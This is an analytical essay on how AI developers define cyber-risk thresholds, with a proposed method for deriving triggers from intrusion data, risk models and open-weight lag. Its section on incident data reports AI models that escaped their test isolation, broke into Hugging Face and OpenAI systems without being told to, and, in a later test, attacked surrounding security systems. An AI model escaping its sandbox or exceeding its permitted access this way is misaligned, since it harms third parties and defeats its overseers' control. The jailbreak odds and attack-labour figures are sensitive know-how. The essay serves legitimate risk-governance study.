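Others expect attackers' advantage to be less lasting. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, compares AI with the easy-to-use hacking tools of the 2000s, which both attackers and serious defenders adopted. It argues that the worst disruption tends to come before defenders adapt. Fleischer (2026), in *How AI is reshaping the economics of cyberattacks and defense*, argues that AI favours attackers only if defenders fail to act. That article appeared 12 days before Chismon's post, so it isn't a reply. The NCSC has also expressed some optimism. Its official Chichester, quoted in Expert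 Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*, said that attackers "aren't omnipotent" and urged defenders to use the models to their own advantage.

These positions are closer than they look. Chismon doesn't rule out agentic defence, but says it isn't ready yet and will take time and research. The NCSC is building an automated system, Cyber Shield, to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Much of the disagreement is about how long the transition will last and how much damage attackers can do during it.

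Chismon's argument is strongest for responding to an attack on a live network, where the two defender tests support it. One defender locked itself out, and another did the most to limit the attack but at the highest cost. The argument is weaker for finding flaws in advance, because a defender can test an exploit on a copy of the system and get the same clear signal as an attacker. AISI's cloud exercise did this and led to several fixes for less than £1,000 in tokens.

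Even there, people were a bottleneck. Having a model read the source code was the easiest to set up but took the most human time overall, because experienced engineers had to sort the serious reports from the many exaggerated ones.

Attackers, too, lack clear feedback at some stages, such as when they have to guess whether a security team has noticed them without showing it. For a spy with one target, a wrong guess may end the operation, much as a wrong defensive action may bring down a company's network. Attackers have the greatest advantage when failure has almost no consequences for them, as in mass attacks on weak targets.

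Chismon suggests that defenders consider an action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility when deciding whether to automate it. Isolating one laptop for an hour is a good candidate by most of these criteria, while changing a firewall rule for the whole company is a poor one. Automating only the safest actions could still raise the chance of stopping an ordinary attack early.

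### Which limits a longer task horizon would relieve

A longer task horizon helps when a stage needs more skilled, connected work than an agent can currently do, but it helps little when the attacker is waiting for something, needs a person's trust or has to be physically present.

| Stage | Main remaining limit | Would a longer horizon help? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Information that isn't online | A little |
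| First access to an unpatched system | Little | A little |
| First access to a well-patched system | Labour and skill | Yes |
| First access by phone | Trust | Hardly |
| Spread without active defenders | Little for the best models, skill for cheaper ones | Yes, for cheaper models |
| Avoiding detection | Caution and judgment | Partly |
| Industrial damage | Specialist labour, hardware and physical access | Partly |
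| Sorting stolen data | Labour and judgment | Yes |
| Getting paid | Waiting and trust | Hardly |

Avoiding detection is the hardest to classify. An agent with a longer task horizon may repeat fewer scans, but if that horizon was measured on tests that never penalise noisy activity, the agent could still set off an alarm in its first hour.

Waiting limits how much AI can speed up a single intrusion. If an attack consists of 20 hours of work and 100 hours of waiting, an agent that works ten times as fast shortens it from 120 hours to 102, or by 15%. But the operator's labour could fall by much more, and the waiting periods of different attacks can overlap, so someone who could run one such attack at a time might run dozens, each taking almost as long as before. This is compatible with *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), in which the NCSC expects AI to raise the speed, scale and efficiency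 of attacks without fundamentally changing what attackers want.

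## What do developers' cyber thresholds say now?

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds mainly by the kind of target a model can attack without help. Google DeepMind defines its threshold by expected harm, and Anthropic's main safety policy has no cyber threshold. None of these definitions uses a task length or an intrusion time. In September 2026, OpenAI declared that a model had crossed its highest cyber threshold, and released the model two days later with stronger safeguards.

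All three policies are voluntary. Each company writes its own definitions, judges whether a model meets them and can revise them when it likes.

### What the definitions cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, has two cyber levels. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI releases a High model only after sufficiently reducing the risk of severe harm. A model at the higher level, Critical, also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

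OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two ways a model can reach Critical. One is to find flaws and, with no human help, build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. The definition sets no time limit, so a model that needs a month would qualify as well as one that needs an hour. It also leaves open how many systems count as "many".

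Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treats cyberattacks as one of three kinds of misuse and calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the February 2025 version, a model reached the cyber uplift level if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. The September 2025 version dropped that number, and a model reaches the level if it gives enough help with such attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

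Google DeepMind (2025) described its new definitions as sharper, and they may be clearer about which harms matter. But expected harm is harder to measure than cost, because it also depends on how many attackers use the model and how well their victims are defended. The tenfold rule wasn't easy to apply either, since it required estimating what an attack costs without AI.

DeepMind runs early-warning tests, then assesses more broadly whether the risk is acceptable. Its safeguards cover model security and release, and some apply before a model reaches a critical level. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 17, 2026, added a second kind of threshold, the tracked capability level, in certain domains.

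Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, has no cyber threshold. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic did not add a cyber threshold when it rewrote the policy in February or in the four revisions it made by July. This may be because the policy covers only the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and very few intrusions come close to being that severe.

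| Threshold | Task length or elapsed time | Attacker's cost | Type of target | Part of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | None | None | Reasonably hardened, for whole operations | Whole operation, or finding and exploiting flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | None | None | Hardened | Building exploits, or the whole attack |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift (September 2025) | None | None (tenfold cut in the previous version) | None | None |
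| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | – | – | – |

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3 Codex, and it kept later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at that level. It doesn't wait for proof that a model has reached High before treating it that way. In December 2025 it was already planning as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

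OpenAI followed the same approach with Astra. On August 7, 2026, it said it couldn't rule out the Critical level. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model met the threshold.

Part of the evidence came from benchmarks. Astra got a perfect score on one in which models must exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different one that it remembered. OpenAI then built a test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

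The stronger evidence comes from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts monitored the work for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to give Astra ideas or steer its research. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser, though the experts later found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the browser's normal protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

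These running times can't be read as task lengths. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents at once, and 64 agents working for all 41 hours of the browser test would total more than 2,600 agent-hours. OpenAI doesn't estimate how long a human expert would have needed, so the test that best matches the Critical definition gives no task horizon.

Results were more mixed in outside testing by Irregular, which included attacks on real browsers, phones and cloud databases. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

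On a strict reading, this evidence falls short of the first Critical condition. One browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, and OpenAI and Irregular may not mean the same thing by "hardened". OpenAI may also have unpublished evidence. Requiring proof on many critical systems would delay the declaration until a model could already do great damage, so declaring early seems sensible. Still, it was a judgment, and another company could have chosen High from the same results.

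The second condition, carrying out a whole attack from a general goal, is closer to what AISI tested on the Zero Energy network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both took over that network, but it had no security team. The definition doesn't specify whether the target is defended.

### What followed the declaration

The Critical finding delayed Astra's release. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company told the White House about the delay. OpenAI released the model on September 3, 27 days after the first warning.

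OpenAI had separately paused some of its training, including some for Astra, for two weeks after another of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28.

The public got Astra with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. OpenAI first gave those abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It is extending access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for organisations and people who verify their identity and do authorised defensive work. OpenAI's tests show how much difference the programme makes:

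| Type of request | Completed with ordinary access | Completed with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Building an exploit to show that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised attack exercises | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The same model is therefore a weak attack tool for most users but a strong one for approved users. In a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the tasks, even with Daybreak Blue. The approach depends on keeping criminals out of approved accounts, so individual members must turn on extra account security.

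Ordinary users may try to get around the restrictions with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. In one set of cyber tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times on Astra would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI's other safeguards would block some of these attempts and could get the user banned, so the real chance of getting useful help should be lower.

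OpenAI also expects its safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive work, so a threshold that triggers too early would disrupt that work for little benefit.

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, although its scaling policy had no cyber threshold that required this. A company can evidently act cautiously without a formal threshold, but outsiders then can't tell in advance what would lead it to restrict a model or when it would lift the restriction.

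Restricted release also works only until a downloadable model catches up. On AISI's narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 caught up with GPT-5.3 Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High. If the same happens with Critical models, OpenAI's restrictions will have given defenders some months to prepare, which may still help a lot.

### What the EU code and California's law add

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess "cyber offence" as a systemic risk. They also have to define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities. The code doesn't specify the measure, so a signatory could use a task horizon, a benchmark score or a set of expert tests.

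OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still defines the risk broadly, as enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", for example by making them much easier for new attackers or much more damaging. A model without a long task horizon could make attacks easier for beginners by completing short tasks for them cheaply.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law specifies the amount of harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident) but lets each developer set the level of AI ability. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in separate documents, so it may have a cyber threshold elsewhere even though its scaling policy doesn't include one.

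SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An agent that follows a criminal's detailed instructions might fall outside this part of the law, even if it caused the same damage as one acting alone. In real cases, the degree of human control can be hard to establish, and Dream and the Taiwanese government disagreed about it after the attacks in July.

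Company frameworks have also influenced the laws. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that these frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53 and the EU's rules. This may be one reason why the laws give developers so much freedom to define their own thresholds.

### Do the thresholds rest on incident data?

None of the published cyber thresholds covered here uses dwell time, breakout time or any other figure from real intrusions. Incidents have influenced the tests and safeguards around the thresholds more than the thresholds themselves.

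The clearest example is the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models were running internal cyber tests with reduced safeguards when they got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's, though nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI turned the breach into a new test, in which it gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. The test measures whether a model stays within its limits, not how capable an attacker it is, so Astra could do better on it and still be more dangerous in a criminal's hands.

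After the breach, OpenAI also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The September decision on Astra still used the existing definition of Critical.

OpenAI's planning for misuse comes closer to the evidence that incident responders collect. OpenAI considers three disasters: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, it asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs. These are the right quantities to compare with real intrusions, but OpenAI publishes no estimates of them.

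The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, recommends similar planning. Its February 2026 report, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, is its first on how company frameworks should handle a specific risk. The Forum advises companies to write detailed scenarios that name the attacker, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage, and to look for bottlenecks that AI could remove. A company could use evidence from past intrusions to fill in such a scenario. However, a company can follow this advice on studying the risk without putting any of those details in its threshold.

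DeepMind has done the most work of this kind, in a study by Rodriguez and colleagues that drew on real incidents to examine costly attack stages. The study could support a threshold based on cost, like the one DeepMind had in early 2025. It would be harder to use for the current wording, because the cost of a stage doesn't show how much harm would follow if AI made that stage cheaper.

### Why developers avoid numbers

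Anthropic argues that it can't yet describe in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In 2024, it said it was dropping fixed tests mainly because tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early, and because the most accurate tests change so often that advance board approval is impractical.

OpenAI's experience supports this. Its models scored 27% on a set of hacking challenges in August 2025 and 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. If OpenAI had set a 50% threshold on those challenges in August, its models would have exceeded it by the end of November. OpenAI has since stopped using its internal version of such challenges because models solve nearly all of them.

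Numerical thresholds can also need frequent revision. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the rate of AI progress. Anthropic revised that threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and acknowledged that it had been difficult to put into practice.

However, OpenAI uses numbers in other fields. In one biology test, models look for mistakes in laboratory procedures, and OpenAI compares their scores with 36.4%, the score of an expert who does better than 80% of their peers. For some newer biology tests, it chose cut-offs after surveying 14 outside experts. It calls these numbers indicative, meaning they inform its decision but don't settle it. The cyber results in the same system card have no such cut-offs. OpenAI has also retired one of the biology tests, partly because a label in the test files revealed how many of the answers were right.

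An indicative number would address some of the developers' objections, because a company could replace it when a test becomes too easy. Setting the number would still require good measurements of how long tasks take people, and cybersecurity has few of these for long tasks.

The main argument against qualitative wording is that it leaves the company to judge whether its own model has crossed the threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, welcomes the tracked capability levels but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability. That matters because the company loses money if its answer delays a release.

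Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and thinks outside bodies should eventually judge whether developers' arguments are adequate. It also gave up its promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, because a company that pauses alone may let less careful competitors take the lead, which a more precise threshold wouldn't prevent.

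Outside review could make qualitative wording more trustworthy, but reviewers would still have to agree on what "hardened" means. OpenAI's own decisions depend heavily on such wording. It kept GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 34 of Irregular's challenges, at High and rated Astra, which solved 86, Critical. The definition doesn't specify how to rate a model that solves 60.

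## How could a threshold be set from intrusion data?

A developer could choose a harmful attack, estimate the length of the task an agent would have to complete to carry it out, and then set the trigger below that length, because AI will keep improving while the developer prepares safeguards. For an attack that requires 40 hours of connected work, the trigger would be about 16.5 hours under one reasonable set of assumptions. Under other assumptions, it could range from one hour to about 100 hours. No developer covered here has published such a calculation.

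The trigger is the measured task horizon at which the developer starts work on stronger safeguards. Finding it takes five steps:

1. Choose the harm.
2. Estimate the labour it requires and the stage that limits it.
3. Decide how often the attacker has to succeed.
4. Fix the test conditions.
5. Lower the result to allow for progress while the developer builds safeguards.

### From a harm to a required horizon

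A new threshold could be based on the theft of research from a well-defended company. Ransomware on a small network would be a poor choice because agents can probably carry it out already, and the estimates for state campaigns are too rough to be of much use.

An intrusion into a hardened firm takes an estimated 240 to 1,000 hours of labour, and the longest stretch of steps that depend on one another takes 10 to 40 hours. If an agent can split the rest of the work into shorter jobs, it needs a task horizon only as long as that stretch. A cautious developer would set the threshold at 10 hours rather than 40, because the lower threshold would be triggered earlier.

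A horizon threshold makes sense only if skilled labour, rather than trust or waiting, limits the attack. Research theft depends mostly on technical work and staying unnoticed, so a horizon is a reasonable but incomplete measure of it.

The success rate the agent needs depends on the attacker. A spy with a single target might want 80%, while a criminal with hundreds of possible victims can make money at 20% or less.

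This difference greatly changes the horizon each attacker needs. If the success curve has a steepness of 1, an agent that succeeds at 40-hour tasks 20% of the time has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2.5 hours. The 80% horizon the criminal needs is then 1/16 of the 40 hours the spy needs. With a steepness of 0.8, which is also realistic, it is 1/32.

### Fixing the test conditions

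The same agent can have very different horizons under different conditions, so the threshold has to specify the target's defences, the token budget and the access the agent starts with.

Zero Energy had no security team. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that AISI warned the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network. A developer that tests only on undefended networks can measure a model's technical skill, but needs other evidence to judge whether the theft would succeed.

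Attackers may use more tokens than the evaluator. Using five times the tokens lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon 3.4-fold. If attackers can get the same gain, a 16.5-hour trigger has to be lowered to about 4.9 hours on the evaluator's test.

An agent that starts with an employee's login skips the work of breaking into the network. To model a theft by outsiders, the developer can either start the agent outside the network or assume that the attacker buys a login.

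A complete threshold might therefore be an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled newcomer 40 hours, on a monitored network, starting from an ordinary employee's login, with up to $1,000 of tokens per attempt. It should apply to the model without its safeguards, since the aim is to determine how much the safeguards have to prevent.

### Working out the trigger

The last step can be written as

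trigger = H / 2^(L/D)

where H is the required horizon, L is the number of months it takes to prepare safeguards, and D is the doubling time of the horizon in months.

If H is 40 hours at 80% reliability, L is six months and D is AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, the horizon doubles 6/4.7, or 1.28, times while the developer works on the safeguards. It grows by a factor of 2.42, so the trigger is 40/2.42, or about 16.5 hours. If the doubling time is half as long, the horizon grows by a factor of 5.87 and the trigger falls to about 6.8 hours.

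Six months is an assumption. OpenAI needed only 27 days for GPT-6 Astra, but it could build on its safeguards for models at the High level. A developer starting from nothing would probably need much longer.

The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Changed assumption | Trigger (80% horizon) |
|---|---|
| None | 16.5 hours |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 23.8 hours |
| Doubling time of 2.35 months | 6.8 hours |
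| Safeguards take 3 months | 25.7 hours |
| Safeguards take 12 months | 6.8 hours |
| Dependent stretch of 10 hours | 4.1 hours |
| No way to split the 240 hours of labour | 99 hours |
| Attacker needs only a 20% success rate | 1.0 hour |
| Attacker has five times the evaluator's tokens | 4.9 hours |

The required horizon affects the trigger most. The trigger is proportional to it, and plausible values for this one attack run from 10 hours to at least 240, depending on how well an agent can split the work. The success rate an attacker needs has the next largest effect, changing the trigger by a factor of 16. Halving the doubling time changes the trigger by a factor of 2.4, and so does doubling the time needed for safeguards, because the two affect the trigger only through their ratio. Better evidence on how intrusions split into shorter jobs would therefore improve the threshold more than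 a better trend line would.

The exception is a sudden jump in ability. A developer that adopted the 16.5-hour trigger in February 2026 would have expected models to reach it in early 2028. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's tasks of up to 12 hours. If progress had continued at that spring's pace, horizons would have grown more than 30-fold in six months, and the trigger would have had to be set at just over an hour.

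Infrequent testing also reduces preparation time. A developer that tests its models every three months may learn up to three months late that one has passed the trigger. Adding those three months to L lowers the trigger to 10.6 hours.

Some of these triggers are also hard to measure. AISI's tasks are too short to confirm a reading of 16.5 hours, and so were METR's before November. The triggers of seven hours or less are easier to check, and the best models had probably passed them on AISI's tasks by April 2026. If safeguards take six months to prepare, a developer that accepted any of the more cautious assumptions behind these shorter triggers should have had its safeguards ready by October.

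### Estimating the harm directly

Even a well-chosen trigger gives no estimate of how much harm a model would add, or how much of that harm safeguards would prevent. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, raise this objection to capability thresholds in general. They also object that benchmark scores leave out how attackers behave, whom they target and how an attack leads to damage. Their alternative, developed mainly at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, is to estimate the harm in dollars per year:

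annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers divide each attack into ATT&CK tactics, such as initial access and lateral movement, and assume that the attack succeeds only if every tactic does. They calculate its chance of success by multiplying the chances for each tactic, so an attacker with a 90% chance at each of nine tactics would succeed 39% of the time.

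The researchers built nine models, each for one combination of attacker, target and method. They sort the attackers by RAND's five levels of operational capacity. The least capable are amateurs who trick companies into paying false invoices, and the most capable are state spies. Two of the models cover ransomware against small and large companies, and two cover sabotage of small and large electricity utilities.

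For each model, the researchers first used police, government and industry data, along with past cases, to estimate the harm without AI. A specialist then reviewed the figures.

Linking AI ability to attackers' results was harder. The researchers used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws that a model must find, exploit or patch. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark. For each chosen task, they asked how an attacker's chances would change with an AI that could solve that task and all the easier ones.

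The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine answered these questions for ransomware against small firms. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their reasons and revised their figures. Each expert made 50 such estimates for this one scenario. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts.

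In the last step, a computer simulation picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times gave a distribution of possible harm instead of a single figure.

### What the risk models found

The small-firm scenario assumes ten criminal groups of about ten people each, attacking firms with 75 to 250 employees. Without AI, a successful attack costs the victim about $800,000, mostly for recovery. Murray and colleagues multiply their best estimates to get annual harm of about $102 million. As a check, they calculate that each criminal would earn about $210,000 a year in ransoms before costs, which they consider plausible.

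The paper also gives the simulated experts' most likely values for two levels of AI. Multiplying those in the same way gives a rough comparison:

| | Without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.80 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
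| Annual harm | $102 million | About $260 million | About $590 million |

Most of the increase from late-2025 AI comes from a higher chance of success, which grows by a factor of 1.7, while attempts per group grow by less than 10%. None of the four factors dominates in all nine scenarios.

The full simulation's result is much less definite: with late-2025 AI, the most likely annual harm is $103 million, but the 5th to 95th percentile range is $9 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of nearly 200. The most likely value is lower than the table's because the estimates for some tactics are lopsided. For initial access, the most likely chance of success is 66%, but the range goes down to 18%. The chances for nine tactics are multiplied together, so a few low draws make the product very small.

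The human experts expected AI to increase the harm much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as much. The two groups' estimates of the chance of success at each tactic differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. No data connect benchmark scores to real attacks, so nobody can check which group is closer to the truth.

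Late-2025 AI increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the reductions. The simulated experts thought AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, and they gave narrower ranges than the researchers had used for the case without AI, which lowered the average. The second effect is an artefact, so the result is weak evidence that AI hinders state espionage.

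Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Their models leave out how defenders would respond, treat each tactic as either fully succeeding or fully failing, and may underestimate rare disasters. The 200-fold range is wide, but the 16.5-hour trigger also varies almost 100-fold when only one assumption changes.

Unlike a horizon, the risk models can help estimate how much safeguards are worth. In the table, late-2025 AI adds roughly $160 million of harm a year. If safeguards kept it away from 80% of the attackers who would otherwise use it, they might prevent about $125 million of that. A developer could then compare this benefit with the value of the legitimate security work the safeguards would block. The researchers left safeguards out because determined attackers can currently get around most of them, but they suggest adding the chance that an attacker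 gets full access as another factor.

A task horizon could also replace the benchmarks as the measure of AI ability. Cybench ranks its tasks by how long the fastest human team took, a rough measure of task length. A scale with longer tasks would stay useful for longer as AI improves. The late-2025 estimates assume an AI that solves 55% of Cybench, but Peters quotes a score of about 82% for Opus 4.5 on a subset of it in November 2025, a month before the paper came out.

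### Objections to a horizon threshold

Tests quickly become too easy. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that every leading model has solved all of AISI's basic tasks since at least February 2026. AISI keeps building harder tests, but it spent five months on Zero Energy, which is longer than its estimated doubling time.

Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, a developer can treat the trigger as reached until a harder test shows otherwise. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra. This approach will sometimes lead to unnecessary safeguards, but it avoids false reassurance from a test that can no longer measure the model's limits.

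Short tasks repeated in bulk are a more serious problem. Martin reports that, according to the NCSC, recent AI-assisted attacks are cheap largely because attackers combine hacking tools with cheap open models or with access to other models from illegal resellers. An agent with a one-hour horizon that tests a million logins may do more harm than one that works on a single company for 40 hours. Bulk attacks need a separate trigger. Lowering the horizon threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the harm depends on how often attackers can afford to repeat the task.

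The difference between labour and elapsed time is easier to handle, because the procedure uses hours of work throughout and never compares a horizon with a dwell time. Its weak point is converting incident records to hours of work, which researchers could improve by timing professional testers on copies of networks from real cases. Speed still matters to defenders, but a developer would have to measure it separately.

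Another objection is that incident data are old by the time anyone can use them. *M-Trends 2026* covers 2025, and KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. The delay matters less for labour estimates, because they describe how long a skilled person needs without AI, and that time changes only when networks, defences or ordinary tools change.

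Older data may even be better for setting a threshold, because once attackers rely on agents, incident records will no longer show how long people need for the same work. Murray and colleagues based their estimates for the case without AI mostly on data from before attackers used AI widely. But old data are a poor guide to which stage limits an attack, since a model that makes exploits easy to develop can change that within months.

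Finally, no fixed threshold can account for how attackers and defenders adapt. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* was published on December 1, the same day as AISI's Zero Energy results. According to KBY Technologies, the agency now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. Defenders can also use the models to find their own mistakes, as AISI did on its cloud platform. If many organisations did the same, the dependent stretch in an attack might get longer, and developers could then raise the threshold.

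Attackers can shorten the stretch by writing better notes for their agents or sharing tools that remove a difficult step, so a threshold needs an expiry date. A developer could repeat the estimate every six months and publish which inputs had changed. Outsiders could then tell whether the developer changed the threshold because of new evidence or relaxed it for convenience.

### Other possible triggers

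The cost per compromise is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. On Zero Energy, where both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, the median cost per compromise fell from $429 to $168 in less than three months.

If a professional tester needed 40 hours for the same job at $60 an hour, the human cost would be $2,400, and the two models would be about six and 14 times cheaper. Under Google DeepMind's old rule, which set the threshold at a tenfold cut in cost, only the cheaper model would have crossed it. If the tester needed 80 hours, both models would have. A cost trigger therefore still depends on an estimate of human labour.

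A cost-based threshold can register cheaper attacks as well as harder ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares costs on tasks that two models both solved every time. Opus 4.5 averaged $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro averaged $0.28, a 45-fold difference that does not affect a task horizon. But sellers can change their prices overnight, and an attacker with stolen access may pay much less than the list price.

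Success against active defenders is the most relevant measure for a well-defended company. The NCSC expects that attacks like those on Zero Energy would probably be detectable, so the main open question is whether a security team would stop them. A developer could set the trigger at, say, one successful theft in five attempts against a standard team. Developers would have to use the same team or automated defender for their results to be comparable.

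A fourth option is to compare an agent's running time with the time defenders take to detect and remove an intruder. Both Astra models' median runs on Zero Energy would fit within Sophos' two-day median dwell time for monitored networks, but neither agent would finish before a team that removes intruders within an hour. But published dwell times describe mostly human intruders, so an agent may have less time.

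| Trigger | Attacks it would catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | Long attacks that need connected work | Misses cheap mass attacks |
| Cost per compromise | Mass attacks and cheaper versions of old ones | Prices change for other reasons |
| Success against active defenders | Attacks on well-defended targets | Expensive, and depends on the defenders |
| Running time within the detection window | Attacks that finish before anyone can respond | Detection times come mostly from human intruders |

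Horizons and costs are fairly easy to measure, so a developer could use both as early warnings for every model and start work on safeguards when either reaches its trigger. It could then use tests against defenders to decide how to release the model. More triggers mean more false alarms, but a false alarm that only starts preparations is much less harmful than one that delays a release.

Evaluators already use this kind of evidence informally. Constantin reports that AISI considers the Zero Energy results to support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. AISI's conclusion is a judgment, because OpenAI's definition of Critical contains none of these four measures.

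### How long one developer's safeguards last

Safeguards on a closed model, which people can use only through its developer, lose much of their value once an open-weight (downloadable) model can do the same work. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the leading closed models on narrow tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated networks. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

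AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few networks to test on. But a threshold for long attacks concerns that kind of work, so the seven-month figure may be more relevant.

Other measurements point to a similar lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) evaluates an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

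That gap in scores can't be converted directly into months, but on The Last Ones, Kimi K3 got about as far as Opus 4.6, which came out in February. If the test conditions were similar, the lag was about five months.

In the worked example, closed models reach the required 40 hours six months after the 16.5-hour trigger. Open-weight models lag by four to seven months, so they reach 40 hours 10 to 13 months after the trigger. If horizons grow twice as fast as the developer assumed, closed models reach 40 hours three months after the trigger, and open-weight models reach it after 7 to 10 months. The safeguards are then three months late for closed models.

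The lag is long enough for three to five rounds of patching at the median pace of 43 days, but probably not for replacing old systems that can't be patched. If defenders need a year's warning and the lag is four months, the trigger has to be set at the level closed models reach eight months before they reach 40 hours, which lowers it from 16.5 hours to 12.3. A threshold meant to protect the public should therefore allow for the time defenders need as well as the time the developer needs.

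Another closed model can end the advantage much sooner. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both came out in April 2026, and The Decoder reports that they scored 71.4% and 68.6% on AISI's expert tasks, a difference within the margin of error. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview could therefore extend the advantage beyond a few weeks only if OpenAI's safeguards also held.

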